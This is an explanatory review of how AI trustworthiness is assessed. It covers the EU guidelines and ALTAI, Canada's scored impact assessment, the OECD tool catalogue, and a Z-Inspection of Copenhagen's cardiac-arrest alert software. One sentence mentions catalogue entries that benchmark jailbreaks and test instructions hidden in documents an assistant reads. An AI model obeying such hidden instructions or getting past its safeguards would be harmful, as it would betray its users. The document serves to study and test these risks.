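# Assessing the Trustworthiness of AI Systems: Ethical Guidelines, Technical Toolkits and the Limits of Measurement

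## The two families of assessment and what they assess

Assessing the trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging whether it deserves the reliance people place on it. Companies, public authorities and researchers assess software that sorts job applications, reads medical scans, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or answers questions in ordinary language. They draw on two kinds of material: ethics guidelines, and software that measures a particular aspect of a model's performance, such as whether it treats men and women alike. Governments, companies and universities have published hundreds of these guidelines.

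*Bridging ethical principles and algorithmic methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2025) starts from two well-known failures. By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruitment software did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. In 2016 journalists reported that an algorithm US courts used to predict reoffending was biased against black people. Both programs produced plausible scores, and it took a separate inquiry to find out whether anyone should rely on them.

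Assessment concerns trustworthiness, which is easy to confuse with trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one person has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted. Someone may have good evidence for trusting a colleague and still be wrong about them, in which case the trust is justified but not "well-grounded". Most philosophers add that trust is more than reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but a clock that breaks disappoints its owner without betraying them. It is disputed whether an AI system is more like the clock or the colleague, but assessors can mostly set this question aside, because on either view somebody has to find out whether the system deserves reliance.

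Assessors need to distinguish a system's trustworthiness from users' trust in it, because the distinction determines what they should measure. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both an objective attribute of a system and users' perception of it. A survey that asks people how much they trust a chatbot measures only their perception. Yet *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) includes such surveys among the evaluation methods it collects from the research literature. Two of the survey studies found that users trust a system more when it is more transparent, which is useful for winning users' trust but doesn't establish whether that trust is justified.

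### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is one of the earliest and most widely recognised attempts to set out what makes an AI system trustworthy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel appointed by the Commission, released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

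The text runs from the general to the particular. Trustworthy AI, in the group's account, is lawful, ethical and robust, where robustness has a social side as well as a technical one. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). Below the principles come seven requirements that a system should meet:

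- Human agency and oversight: people can still make informed decisions of their own, and someone supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, and also looks after the quality of its data and controls who has access.
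- Transparency: people can trace how a result came about, get an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and open to people with disabilities, and those with a stake in it have a say throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, future generations included, and does not harm the environment.
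- Accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

Accuracy, redress and benefit to future generations are very different things to check. An engineer can compute accuracy from a set of test cases in an afternoon. Redress depends on whether an office handles complaints and whether it ever reverses a decision, which no one can learn by testing the model. It is hard to say what would count as evidence of benefit to future generations.

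The requirements have no legal force of their own. The EU later passed a binding law on AI, the AI Act, whose preamble recalls the guidelines and describes the seven as "non-binding ethical principles" (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27*). The list has nonetheless become a common reference point, and it resembles what other bodies have written. Papademas and colleagues compared ten earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines, each covering between six and 200 documents, and found a counterpart for each requirement among the most common principles. Professional responsibility is also common, but the list has no separate requirement for it. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than ten reviews would suggest, since the reviews are likely to have drawn on many of the same documents.

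It is also easier to agree on guidelines when they are loosely worded. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026) quotes Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, who called the guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". However, after a pilot in the second half of 2019, the group made the requirements more practical by turning them into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which it presented in July 2020.

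### Broad guidance and exact tools

Papademas and colleagues divide existing assessment methods into two broad categories. Methods in the first, which can be called ethics-based assessment, start from ethical principles and use guidance, questions and documents. They cover the whole system, including the people around it, throughout its life, but often provide no means of precise quantification. The second category consists of technical toolkits, which are software that computes figures for particular properties of a model or dataset. They are good at quantifying, but each covers only a narrow part of trustworthiness.

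The first family includes ALTAI, the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, the World Economic Forum's 2022 framework for trust in technology, and two American documents from 2023: an AI maturity model from the research organisation MITRE and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second family includes AI Fairness 360, which detects bias; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests how well a model withstands deliberate attacks; AI Explainability 360 and Captum, which help people interpret a model's outputs; and Uncertainty Quantification 360, which estimates how much confidence to place in a prediction. HELM, a benchmark for language models, measures several properties, including accuracy, fairness and robustness.

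A toolkit produces its figures with metrics, which are rules that turn observations of a system into numbers. Suppose a bank's software approves 60 of every 100 loan applications from men and 45 of every 100 from women. One simple metric of fairness is the gap between the two rates, here 15 percentage points. Someone then has to set a threshold, the value at which the system passes or fails. The bank's software would fail at a threshold of 10 points and pass at 20. No threshold can settle whether the applicants knew that software was judging them, or whether a rejected applicant can reach a human being. An ethics-based assessment would cover both questions, usually without producing a number.

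Papademas and colleagues also find that both families involve self-assessment to varying degrees, which they say introduces subjectivity. In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system assesses it, while in a third-party assessment, a body independent of both builder and user does so. To address the subjectivity, Papademas and colleagues introduce algorithmic criteria by adapting PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms for ranking web pages.

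The word "subjectivity" covers two separate worries, that assessors may have an interest in the result and that they have to use judgement. A company that assesses its own product has a reason to judge it favourably, and using an outside assessor removes at least some of that bias. But outside assessors still have to decide what "adequate" human oversight means, and they may decide differently. With a toolkit, the bank and its harshest critic should get the same 15 points from the same records. But the bank's engineers may have chosen the metric and the records, so the bank's interests can still affect the result, and whoever set the threshold also made a judgement.

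The two families are ideal types, and many real methods fall between them. McCormack and Bendechache screened 392 papers and sorted the 34 most relevant into four classes: conceptual proposals not yet tested or specified in detail, manual methods (mostly questionnaires), automated methods, and semi-automated methods. Some of the questionnaires produce scores. In one, assessors answer weighted questions on a three-point scale. Another, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has 100 indicators and lets readers compare companies such as OpenAI and Meta. In semi-automated methods, software does the computing, and a person sets the thresholds or decides how much of one property to give up for another. One such tool shows users charts of where bias might arise and lets them change the weight of each feature and retrain the model until the result seems fair to them. Toolkits can also include written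 guidance, such as the educational material and advice on communicating uncertainty that come with Uncertainty Quantification 360.

Still, the division holds as a tendency. In the same review, fully automated methods mostly assessed fairness, which has established metrics, while methods that covered several aspects of trustworthiness at once were mainly conceptual or manual. The review also found that researchers working on similar systems in similar industries used inconsistent criteria, and it calls for benchmarks and acceptable thresholds specific to each use.

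### What the available tools cover

A review of 34 papers reveals little about which tools organisations can use. The closest thing to a census of these tools is the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public database to which anyone may submit a tool. Papademas and colleagues (2026) analysed the catalogue as it stood on 17 July 2025, when it held 938 tools. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems that meet certain criteria.

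They went through every entry and counted how many tools served each objective on the OECD's list, which overlaps with the seven European requirements but is more finely divided. They then split the counts by type of tool. Technical tools are software and correspond to the toolkit family. Procedural tools, such as checklists, risk frameworks and template policies, correspond fairly well to ethics-based assessment. Educational tools, meaning courses and training guides, fit neither family and were the rarest type. For the marks, they also tallied which stages of a system's life each one covers, who should use it and what skills it requires.

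Transparency was the objective with the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Together, these three accounted for most of the technical tools. Procedural tools clustered around transparency, fairness and privacy, which makes sense because forms and checklists suit documentation and consent. Few tools of any type addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Papademas and colleagues suggest that people built the tools that were easiest to build or most in demand, and that regulatory and public pressure over algorithmic bias may have led to more fairness tools. This explanation is plausible, but a count of tools can't test it.

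The marks most often address the stages after a model is built, namely verification and validation, and operation and monitoring. They give much less attention to planning, design and data collection, yet flaws such as biased data enter early and may be costly to fix by the time a certifier finds them. The nature of certification may explain part of this imbalance, since it requires a finished product, and with only 24 marks, a handful of new ones could change the ranking of stages. The intended users are chiefly data scientists, developers and business leaders, with policymakers and regulators far behind, and the skills most in demand include programming and data management. The researchers conclude that companies use the marks largely to regulate themselves.

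The researchers acknowledge that they adopted the OECD's categories without recoding any entries, so the reliability of their tallies depends on the OECD's labels. According to the OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it retrieves part of the technical collection automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and takes only projects in the 90th percentile of popularity for the relevant principle. For these projects, the OECD uses ChatGPT to fill in fields such as the principle, the life-cycle stage and the target users.

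Where two labels are close in meaning, a project's classification may depend heavily on how a language model read its description. Explainability is close to transparency, and the researchers note that the difference between the two is ambiguous. Digital security is close to robustness. The 2026 study gives defence against adversarial attacks as an example of security, whereas the 2025 paper lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests for such attacks, under robustness. Part of the apparent shortage of tools for explainability and digital security could therefore result from how projects were classified. The shortage of tools for environmental sustainability seems more certain, because energy use is hard to mistake for anything else on the list and earlier reviews found that the ethics guidelines neglect it too.

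The catalogue has also kept growing, though the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools. Of twenty entries uploaded between 12 October and 12 November 2026, at least six deal with the security of AI systems and none with energy use. The security entries include a benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and a test environment for instructions that attackers hide in documents an AI assistant will read. These uploads suggest that the gap in security may be closing, although twenty entries are too few to overturn a count of 938.

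## From principles to questions: checklists and scored questionnaires

People who write questionnaires for assessing AI break principles down into questions that an organisation can answer more easily. To assess whether a system respects human autonomy, they might ask whether the organisation has trained the staff who supervise it, whether it keeps a log of decisions and whether customers can complain. The EU's ALTAI and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment both work this way. An organisation that completes ALTAI gets a private diagram and some advice, while a Canadian government department gets a score that determines the rules it has to follow.

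### One branch of ALTAI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI divided each of its seven requirements into aspects and wrote questions for each aspect. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, for example, transparency, which stems from the principle of explicability, has three aspects: traceability, explainability and communication. One of the two questions for explainability is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions.

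The two questions cover less than the principle behind them. According to their introduction, everyone a decision affects, directly or indirectly, should get an explanation so that they can contest it. The questions mention only users, whom the list elsewhere distinguishes from "subjects", the people decisions affect. At the bank in the earlier example, the loan officers are users and the applicants are subjects. Read literally, the questions would let the bank answer yes to both if it explained every score to its loan officers and surveyed them each month, even if rejected applicants learned nothing. The introduction also says that some models' decisions can't be fully explained, and that the need for explanation depends on the context and on how much harm an error could do. The organisation therefore has to judge how much explanation its own system needs.

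Other questions leave less room for interpretation. One question under traceability is whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a particular decision. An engineer can check this by picking a decision and trying to trace its data.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI piloted an early version of the list, which was included in the 2019 guidelines. According to the European Commission, more than 350 participants took part. They could fill in one of two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents, or submit examples of good practice through an online forum. The group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. In response to the feedback, it shortened the list, let respondents skip questions that their earlier answers had made irrelevant, separated legal duties from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that are open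 to interpretation. Some of these adjectives remain in ALTAI, which has questions about "adequate" logging, "appropriate" training material and a "proper" procedure for results in which the system has low confidence.

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI tools in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and argues that designers should explain why they chose one safeguard over another, as well as answering yes or no. This requires knowledge of fundamental rights for some questions and of cybersecurity for others. The expert group likewise recommends that a mixed team complete the list, including developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system.

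### From answers to a diagram

ALTAI is also available as a web tool, built by a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland. Respondents answer each question by choosing from set options or typing a response, and their answers affect which questions come next. *How to complete ALTAI*, the instructions from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, explains the tool's colour code. Questions on a white background concern the features of the system, answers to blue questions contribute to recommendations, and red text marks where the organisation assesses its own compliance. According to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023), this self-assessment comes at the end of each section and uses a five-point scale from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate").

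Once the questionnaire is complete, the tool produces a list of recommendations and a radar diagram, a web-shaped chart with one axis for each requirement. The documentation does not disclose how answers become scores. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, also noted that users can't tell how much each question contributes or what the tool does with typed answers.

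The diagram probably plots the ratings that organisations give themselves. The instructions describe it as showing the "self-assessed level of adherence" to the requirements, and published results fit this reading. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports an assessment of an industrial AI system that scored lower for human oversight and societal well-being than for the other requirements, yet the tool made no recommendations about either. This would be odd if the same answers produced both the scores and the advice, so the scores probably come from the red ratings and the advice from the blue questions.

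Rajamäki and colleagues found a similar mismatch in three trials of technology for older people. Technical robustness and safety scored worst overall and has the most questions in ALTAI, yet two of the three trials received no recommendations on it. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness drew 43 recommendations, more than any other requirement.

Much of the advice restates ALTAI's own questions as instructions. In two of the trials, the tool recommended considering regular surveys of users about their understanding of the system's decisions, and in one of these it also recommended explaining the decisions to them. These recommendations repeat the two explainability questions. The advice is a serviceable to-do list, but a team that had read the questions carefully would already know most of it.

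Radclyffe and colleagues are more impressed by ALTAI. They call it objective and count it as a strength that it reduces a governance review to a number. That seems too generous if the number is a company's rating of itself on a scale from 0 to 4. Their other points in its favour are stronger. ALTAI moves the discussion from principles to procedures, it covers far more than technical risk, and its recommendations give an organisation somewhere to start.

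They also find several faults. ALTAI doesn't adjust for how risky a system is, so software that allocates aeroplane seats faces the same standard as software that controls the flight. It also doesn't adjust for an organisation's size or experience with AI, so a start-up may hesitate to publish low scores that are reasonable for its stage. Organisations can't see how they compare with their peers. They are supposed to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they begin, but failing that assessment doesn't affect the ALTAI score. Radclyffe and colleagues call this an urgent oversight, and it is probably the most serious fault, because a system that violates people's rights could still score well.

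### Answers that carry points

Canada's federal government publishes its scoring rules. Departments have to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce the risk), worth up to 77. More than 60% of the risk points come from questions about the data a system uses and the impact of its decisions.

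The department adds up the risk points to get a raw score, and subtracts 15% of that score only if it has earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum raw score. A system that scores 25% or less is in Level I, where the department expects hardly any impact. Level II goes up to 50%, Level III goes up to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV, for systems whose decisions could affect people very seriously.

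The level determines what the department must do under the directive, such as what kind of peer review to get and how much to involve people in decisions. The deduction changes the level only for systems that score not far above a boundary. A system at 55% would drop to about 47%, moving from Level III to Level II, but one at 65% would stay in Level III.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a pay assistant shows how this works in practice. The department had a backlog of public servants' pay problems and planned an AI assistant to look up information and advise the staff who resolve the cases. The assistant would start with cases that had been open for more than a year. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, whose maximum scores appear in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact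 Assessment tool*.

| | Earlier version | Version of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk questions | 51 | 65 |
| Maximum raw score | 126 | 169 |
| Mitigation questions | 34 | 41 |
| Maximum mitigation score | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigation points needed for the 15% deduction | 37 | 62 |

The pay assistant scored 54 risk points. Eight came from questions about the project, including three because the project was under intense public scrutiny and three because its clients were particularly vulnerable. Questions about the system's role and the impact of its decisions added 15, including four because the system would make decisions or assessments requiring judgement. The remaining 31 came from questions about data, including four for using personal information and four for using several data sources.

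The department earned 38 of 46 points, or 83%, on mitigation, so it qualified for the deduction. This lowers its score by 15%, from 54 to 45.9, which the published assessment rounds to 46. That is about 36% of the maximum of 126, which puts the project in Level II. The department must have an expert review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must also tell people in plain language that it uses the system, and give them a meaningful explanation when a decision denies them a benefit.

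Anyone can repeat this arithmetic and get the same result, but the inputs are the department's own statements, and two of them contradict each other. The department said the system would connect to other IT systems, which added four risk points. It also said the system would use information only within a closed system with no connections to any other, which earned a mitigation point. Correcting either answer would leave the project in Level II. Without that mitigation point, the department would still have 37 mitigation points, just enough to keep the deduction.

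Other answers depend on how the department read the question. It rated the effect on people's health and well-being as moderate, which added two risk points, but its written explanation describes only benefits, such as less stress for pay staff. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although a public servant who has waited more than a year for correct pay might disagree. Changing one or two such ratings would not have changed the level, because the project would have needed about 11 more risk points and two fewer mitigation points to reach Level III.

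This assessment dates from the design phase, so many of the 38 mitigation points are for things the department said it would do, such as recording every recommendation in an audit trail. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what they built. They must also publish the final results and provide documents as evidence on request. These rules give outsiders something to check, whereas ALTAI's results are confidential.

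Under the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, since nobody should get credit for a safeguard they can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department can get a lower risk score by not knowing about a problem than by admitting to it. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out revised questions that partly address this. For instance, a department can answer "unsure" when asked whether its data represent the people it serves, but must then explain why.

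Canada's points also provide the weighting by risk that Radclyffe and colleagues find lacking in ALTAI, because riskier systems face stricter rules. But a low score means only that a system's decisions are unlikely to do much damage, and the system may still make them badly. Even the mitigation points are mostly for having a process, such as testing the data for bias, whatever the tests find. And since the Treasury Board Secretariat has changed the questions and the maximum scores, scores from different versions can't be compared directly. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress.

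The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, has no scoring. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* describes it as voluntary guidance on managing risks throughout a system's life. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would first decide who is responsible for the system (govern). It would then work out whom the system might harm, perhaps older applicants (map), test how often the system wrongly rejects them (measure) and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage). The framework sets no pass mark and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two employers could follow every step, find the same error rate and reach opposite decisions.

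### Are the principles too vague to act on?

Some critics think the problem starts with the principles themselves. Brent Mittelstadt's influential *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) makes this case by comparing AI development with medicine. Doctors also work from a few broad principles, but they share the aim of helping the patient, and they have a long professional tradition, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability when they fail. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers lack all of these. Agreement on a word like "fairness" may then hide disagreement about what fairness requires, and the principle gives developers no way to settle it.

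Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2023), arguing that the principles are too contested or incoherent to apply, that the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics, and that companies face no consequences for breaking the principles.

Thomas Metzinger, the expert-group member who called the European guidelines deliberately vague, blamed industry's influence within the group. In an April 2019 newspaper article, he described helping to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final text replaced the red lines with a list of concerns. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", in which companies encourage debate about ethics to look responsible and delay binding law.

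The questionnaires address part of this criticism. Questions such as whether a system keeps a log or has a stop button are clear enough to act on, and a wrong answer can be exposed. Canada's assessment is also mandatory, and the resulting impact level carries duties. The vagueness returns when an answer is a matter of degree, as with "adequate" logging or "moderate" impact, and when requirements conflict. Rajamäki and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how to rank ethical principles or resolve conflicts between them. In all three of their trials, ALTAI advised the teams to document and explain any trade-offs between values, which leaves the teams to decide which trade-offs to make.

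Loose wording also has some merit. The expert group intended organisations to use ALTAI flexibly, picking the relevant questions and adding their own. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes trying this with a prototype that brakes automatically when it detects a pedestrian in front of a car. Several questions didn't apply. Drivers deal with the car as a whole rather than with each subsystem, so questions about emotional attachment and about whether people know they are interacting with an AI system were irrelevant. A supplier of one component also can't answer questions about society and the environment on its own.

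Other questions, though, led to specific design decisions. A question about over-reliance led the team to conclude that drivers need to know when the system is ready to step in, perhaps from a light on the dashboard. A question about detecting harmful behaviour exposed a gap in how the system would learn from its mistakes. The planned versions that share data with the manufacturer could learn about missed pedestrians from the driver's braking or from a collision, but drivers would need a way to report needless braking, such as a button. The versions without a network connection had no such way to learn from either mistake.

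This is decent evidence that general questions can direct action when the people answering them know the system well, but it is a single case, and some of the assessors helped develop the prototype. The assessors also found ALTAI too general in places and recommended less repetitive versions for different industries and stages of development. More specific questions would apply to fewer systems, since a question written for braking systems is of little use to a hospital.

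Elettra Bietti defended ethics more broadly in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Bietti accepted that companies use the language of ethics as cover, but argued that critics are wrong to dismiss moral reasoning along with it. Metzinger's own complaint illustrates the point, because the case for banning a use of AI outright is itself an ethical argument. Bietti's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks ethics has nothing to offer, but it doesn't show that any particular questionnaire works.

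The worry about ethics washing applies particularly to self-assessment. Radclyffe and colleagues consider it an advantage that ALTAI could "de-risk" an organisation. They write that if a system fails after scoring well, the organisation can say it did everything that could reasonably be expected, provided the tool is kept up to date. Yet the organisation may have awarded itself that score, and the expert group explicitly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements. People harmed by the system could fairly ask to see the answers behind the diagram and the documents that support them.

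## Expert panels and ethics audits

ALTAI and Canada's assessment use prewritten questions. In other ethics-based methods, a group of people discusses a particular system and decides what about it needs attention. One such method, Z-Inspection, grew out of a university project in which computer scientists tried to assess a real AI system against the 2019 European guidelines. According to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), the computer scientists could examine the technology but lacked the knowledge to judge how it suited its field or to recognise the ethical problems it raised, so they recruited people who had that knowledge.

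### How a Z-Inspection works

At the start of an inspection, the organisers check whether any expert has a conflict of interest. They agree with the system's owners on what will happen to the results and how much the experts may publish, and they decide which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. The team should include specialists in the field, engineers, lawyers and ethicists, along with people who will use the system and people it will affect. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, since a small team is likely to miss something and a big one spends too much time on communication.

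The team then builds socio-technical scenarios, which describe who is involved when the system is in use, what each of them expects and what happens at every step. The owners present the system in a series of workshops and answer questions. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how people would use the system, so the team asks them for precise claims and supporting evidence.

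Next, the experts split into working groups, such as doctors, engineers and lawyers, and each group writes down its concerns in its own words. They then map each concern onto the seven European requirements. In an inspection of software that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients, one concern was that it could be hard to link an image to the score the system gave it. The team filed this under human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. This order lets a radiologist raise a problem without knowing any ethics, and the mapping then puts it in terms the other groups share.

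Which requirement a concern is filed under depends a good deal on who files it. In the COVID-19 inspection, more than 40 experts raised more than 50 concerns, and different groups filed similar concerns under very different requirements. No one person could keep track of the whole list, so the team wrote software to find descriptions with similar meanings. Members of each group then agreed on a final version.

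The experts also look for tensions, where serving one value harms another, and their advice depends on the kind of tension. A true dilemma would face any AI system built for the task, so the owners should say openly which value they have favoured. A dilemma in practice comes from the features of a particular system, and more data or testing may ease it. In a false dilemma, some available option serves both values, and the team recommends it. The inspection ends with recommendations, sometimes followed by regular checks as the system and its surroundings change.

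### Cardiac arrest on the emergency line

Dispatchers on Copenhagen's emergency line were missing about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. In autumn 2020 the emergency service began using software that transcribes calls live and alerts the dispatcher when the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher should then ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, but may disregard the alert after that.

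Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) report on a Z-Inspection of this system in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. About 30 people took part, with backgrounds in computer science, ethics, law, social science and medicine. Two of them, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, had initiated the system and co-wrote the paper. The paper describes the inspection as a self-assessment carried out jointly with independent experts. The panel excluded Corti, the start-up that built the software, because of a possible conflict of interest.

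The panel worked from two clinical studies and interviews with the system's owners. In one study, researchers ran the software on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The software recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster, with a median time of 44 seconds against 54. But only 20.9% of its alerts were real arrests, compared with 33% for the dispatchers. That is nearly four false alarms for every arrest it recognised, against about two for the dispatchers.

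The other study, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg et al., 2021), was a randomised trial of 5,242 calls. The software again recognised more arrests than dispatchers alone, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. The panel reproduced this result from anonymised trial data. It had no access to the recordings or the details of the model, and it did not assess whether the system was legal.

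Anyone comparing accuracy figures alone would probably have approved the software. The panel asked why accurate alerts hadn't helped. Zicari and colleagues offer hypotheses to check: dispatchers may have distrusted the alerts, tired of false alarms, or found the alert on the screen too easy to overlook. Yet in their first recommendation they treat distrust as settled, writing that the trial "showed an important lack of trust".

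After merging the working groups' results, the panel had ten concerns:

| Concern | European requirement |
|---|---|
| It is unclear whether the software should advise dispatchers or control them | Human agency and oversight |
| It is unclear whether patients, dispatchers or both were the participants in the trial, and only dispatchers gave written consent | Human agency and oversight (as a matter of fundamental rights) |
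| Callers' personal information may need more protection | Privacy and data governance |
| The training data may not cover enough languages, accents and voices | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| The trials lacked a diverse group of patients or dispatchers | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| False alarms could harm patients | Technical robustness and safety |
| The model may be open to cyberattack | Technical robustness and safety |
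| It is unclear whether the software is a medical device and whether anyone checked its safety sufficiently | Technical robustness and safety |
| Dispatchers can't tell what set off an alert | Transparency |
| It is unclear what the system adds | Societal and environmental well-being |

Many of these are open questions, not faults the panel found, and readers can easily miss the difference. The panel wrote that the model "may suffer" from security weaknesses, but it had not tested the model's security. *How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI Guidelines in Practice*, a DataEthics.eu summary for general readers, turned this into a statement that the data lacked adequate protection.

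Nothing on the list falls under accountability, although the panel had discussed how hard it would be for an injured person to prove that the software was at fault. Zicari and colleagues admit that fitting a discussion into fixed categories loses some nuance, and here it seems to have left out the accountability requirement entirely.

The panel also listed nine tensions and classed eight of them as true dilemmas. At least one of the eight looks misclassified. The panel traced the tension between fairness and accuracy to bias in the training data and recommended data that better represent the population, but a problem that better data might ease is a dilemma in practice. The label matters because the main advice to owners facing a true dilemma is to be open about the choice they have made.

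A harder question was whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert at all. Zicari and colleagues reason that letting dispatchers overrule the software will probably lead to more deaths, since it catches more cardiac arrests than they do. But requiring them to follow every alert would send ambulances to many more false alarms, leaving those crews unable to help anyone else. The panel left the question open because it would have needed to estimate how many lives each policy put at risk, and the trial had not tracked patient outcomes. The system's owners said that measuring those outcomes would have taken a trial at several centres or about eight years.

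The five recommendations were to explain the alerts, to use more representative data or warn dispatchers about calls the software handles badly, to involve patients and callers, to study how the dispatcher's questions affect accuracy, and to ask the authorities whether the software needs certification as a medical device.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined the recommendation on explanations more closely. They argue that without an explanation, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey it or ignore it, so the software isn't really supporting a decision. There is also a circular problem, because dispatchers have little reason to act on the alerts until a trial has shown that the software helps, and a trial can't show that unless they act on them.

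Highlighting the words that triggered an alert might avoid this problem. But such explanations are often approximations and can misrepresent what the model did, and some experimental evidence suggests that they make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Amann and colleagues conclude that the need for explanations has to be judged system by system, and warn against making them a general legal requirement.

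### What happened afterwards

Zicari and colleagues report no change to the software and leave the verification of claims to a later paper. The regional authority, Region Hovedstaden, included the tool in its 2021 catalogue of AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* ("Artificial intelligence benefits patients"), describing it as a regular aid for dispatchers that made it possible to recognise 10% more cardiac arrests. The entry mentions neither the inspection nor the awkward result of the trial. Research on the software continued. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of the field, lists a 2023 study by Blomberg and colleagues that analysed errors after the software came into use. It is unclear whether the inspection had anything to do with that study.

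Inspections may have more effect on systems that are still being designed. When a panel discussed a planned tool to help dermatologists recognise malignant skin lesions, its experts disagreed, and Vetter and colleagues consider both sides reasonable. The disagreement led the tool's owners to refine its main goal.

Corti replied to the Copenhagen report in December 2021, in a comment that DataEthics.eu added to its summary. Corti's chief technology officer, Lars Maaløe, passed on a list of technical errors in the report. According to the list, the panel had confused the part of the software that recognises speech with the language model, which only helps to correct spelling. It had also cited a paper as a description of the cardiac arrest system, when the paper was about a tool for finding questions in recorded speech. The panel had complained that nobody could explain why the software understood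 some foreign-language calls and not others. Corti answered that the software was designed only for Danish and that any correct alert on an English call was due to chance.

The panel's main concerns still hold after these corrections. The last correction strengthens the concern about fairness, because some people who need ambulances don't speak Danish. But the errors show a drawback of the panel's working independently of the company. The panel makes another error in its recommendations when it suggests that explanations might point to a caller's tone of voice or breathing sounds, although by its own account the software works only from the words. It was sensible to keep Corti off the panel, but the owners could still have asked the company to check the technical description before publication.

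### What a panel adds and what it costs

The trial provided the most important fact in the Copenhagen case, that better alerts had not led to better recognition. The panel suggested possible reasons and raised problems outside the trial, such as who would be liable if a dispatcher ignored a correct alert. A panel can also skip what doesn't apply. Vetter and colleagues found much of ALTAI's section on robustness irrelevant to their cases, because it concerns cyberattacks and the devices they assessed weren't connected to the internet.

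Expert panels take a lot of people's time. The Copenhagen case drew on four online workshops, attended by 23, 29, 23 and 8 people, and on separate working group meetings. The experts are unpaid volunteers, which helps keep them independent but also means some contribute much more than others. Past panels couldn't find enough qualified people to review code, check security or try to make a system fail.

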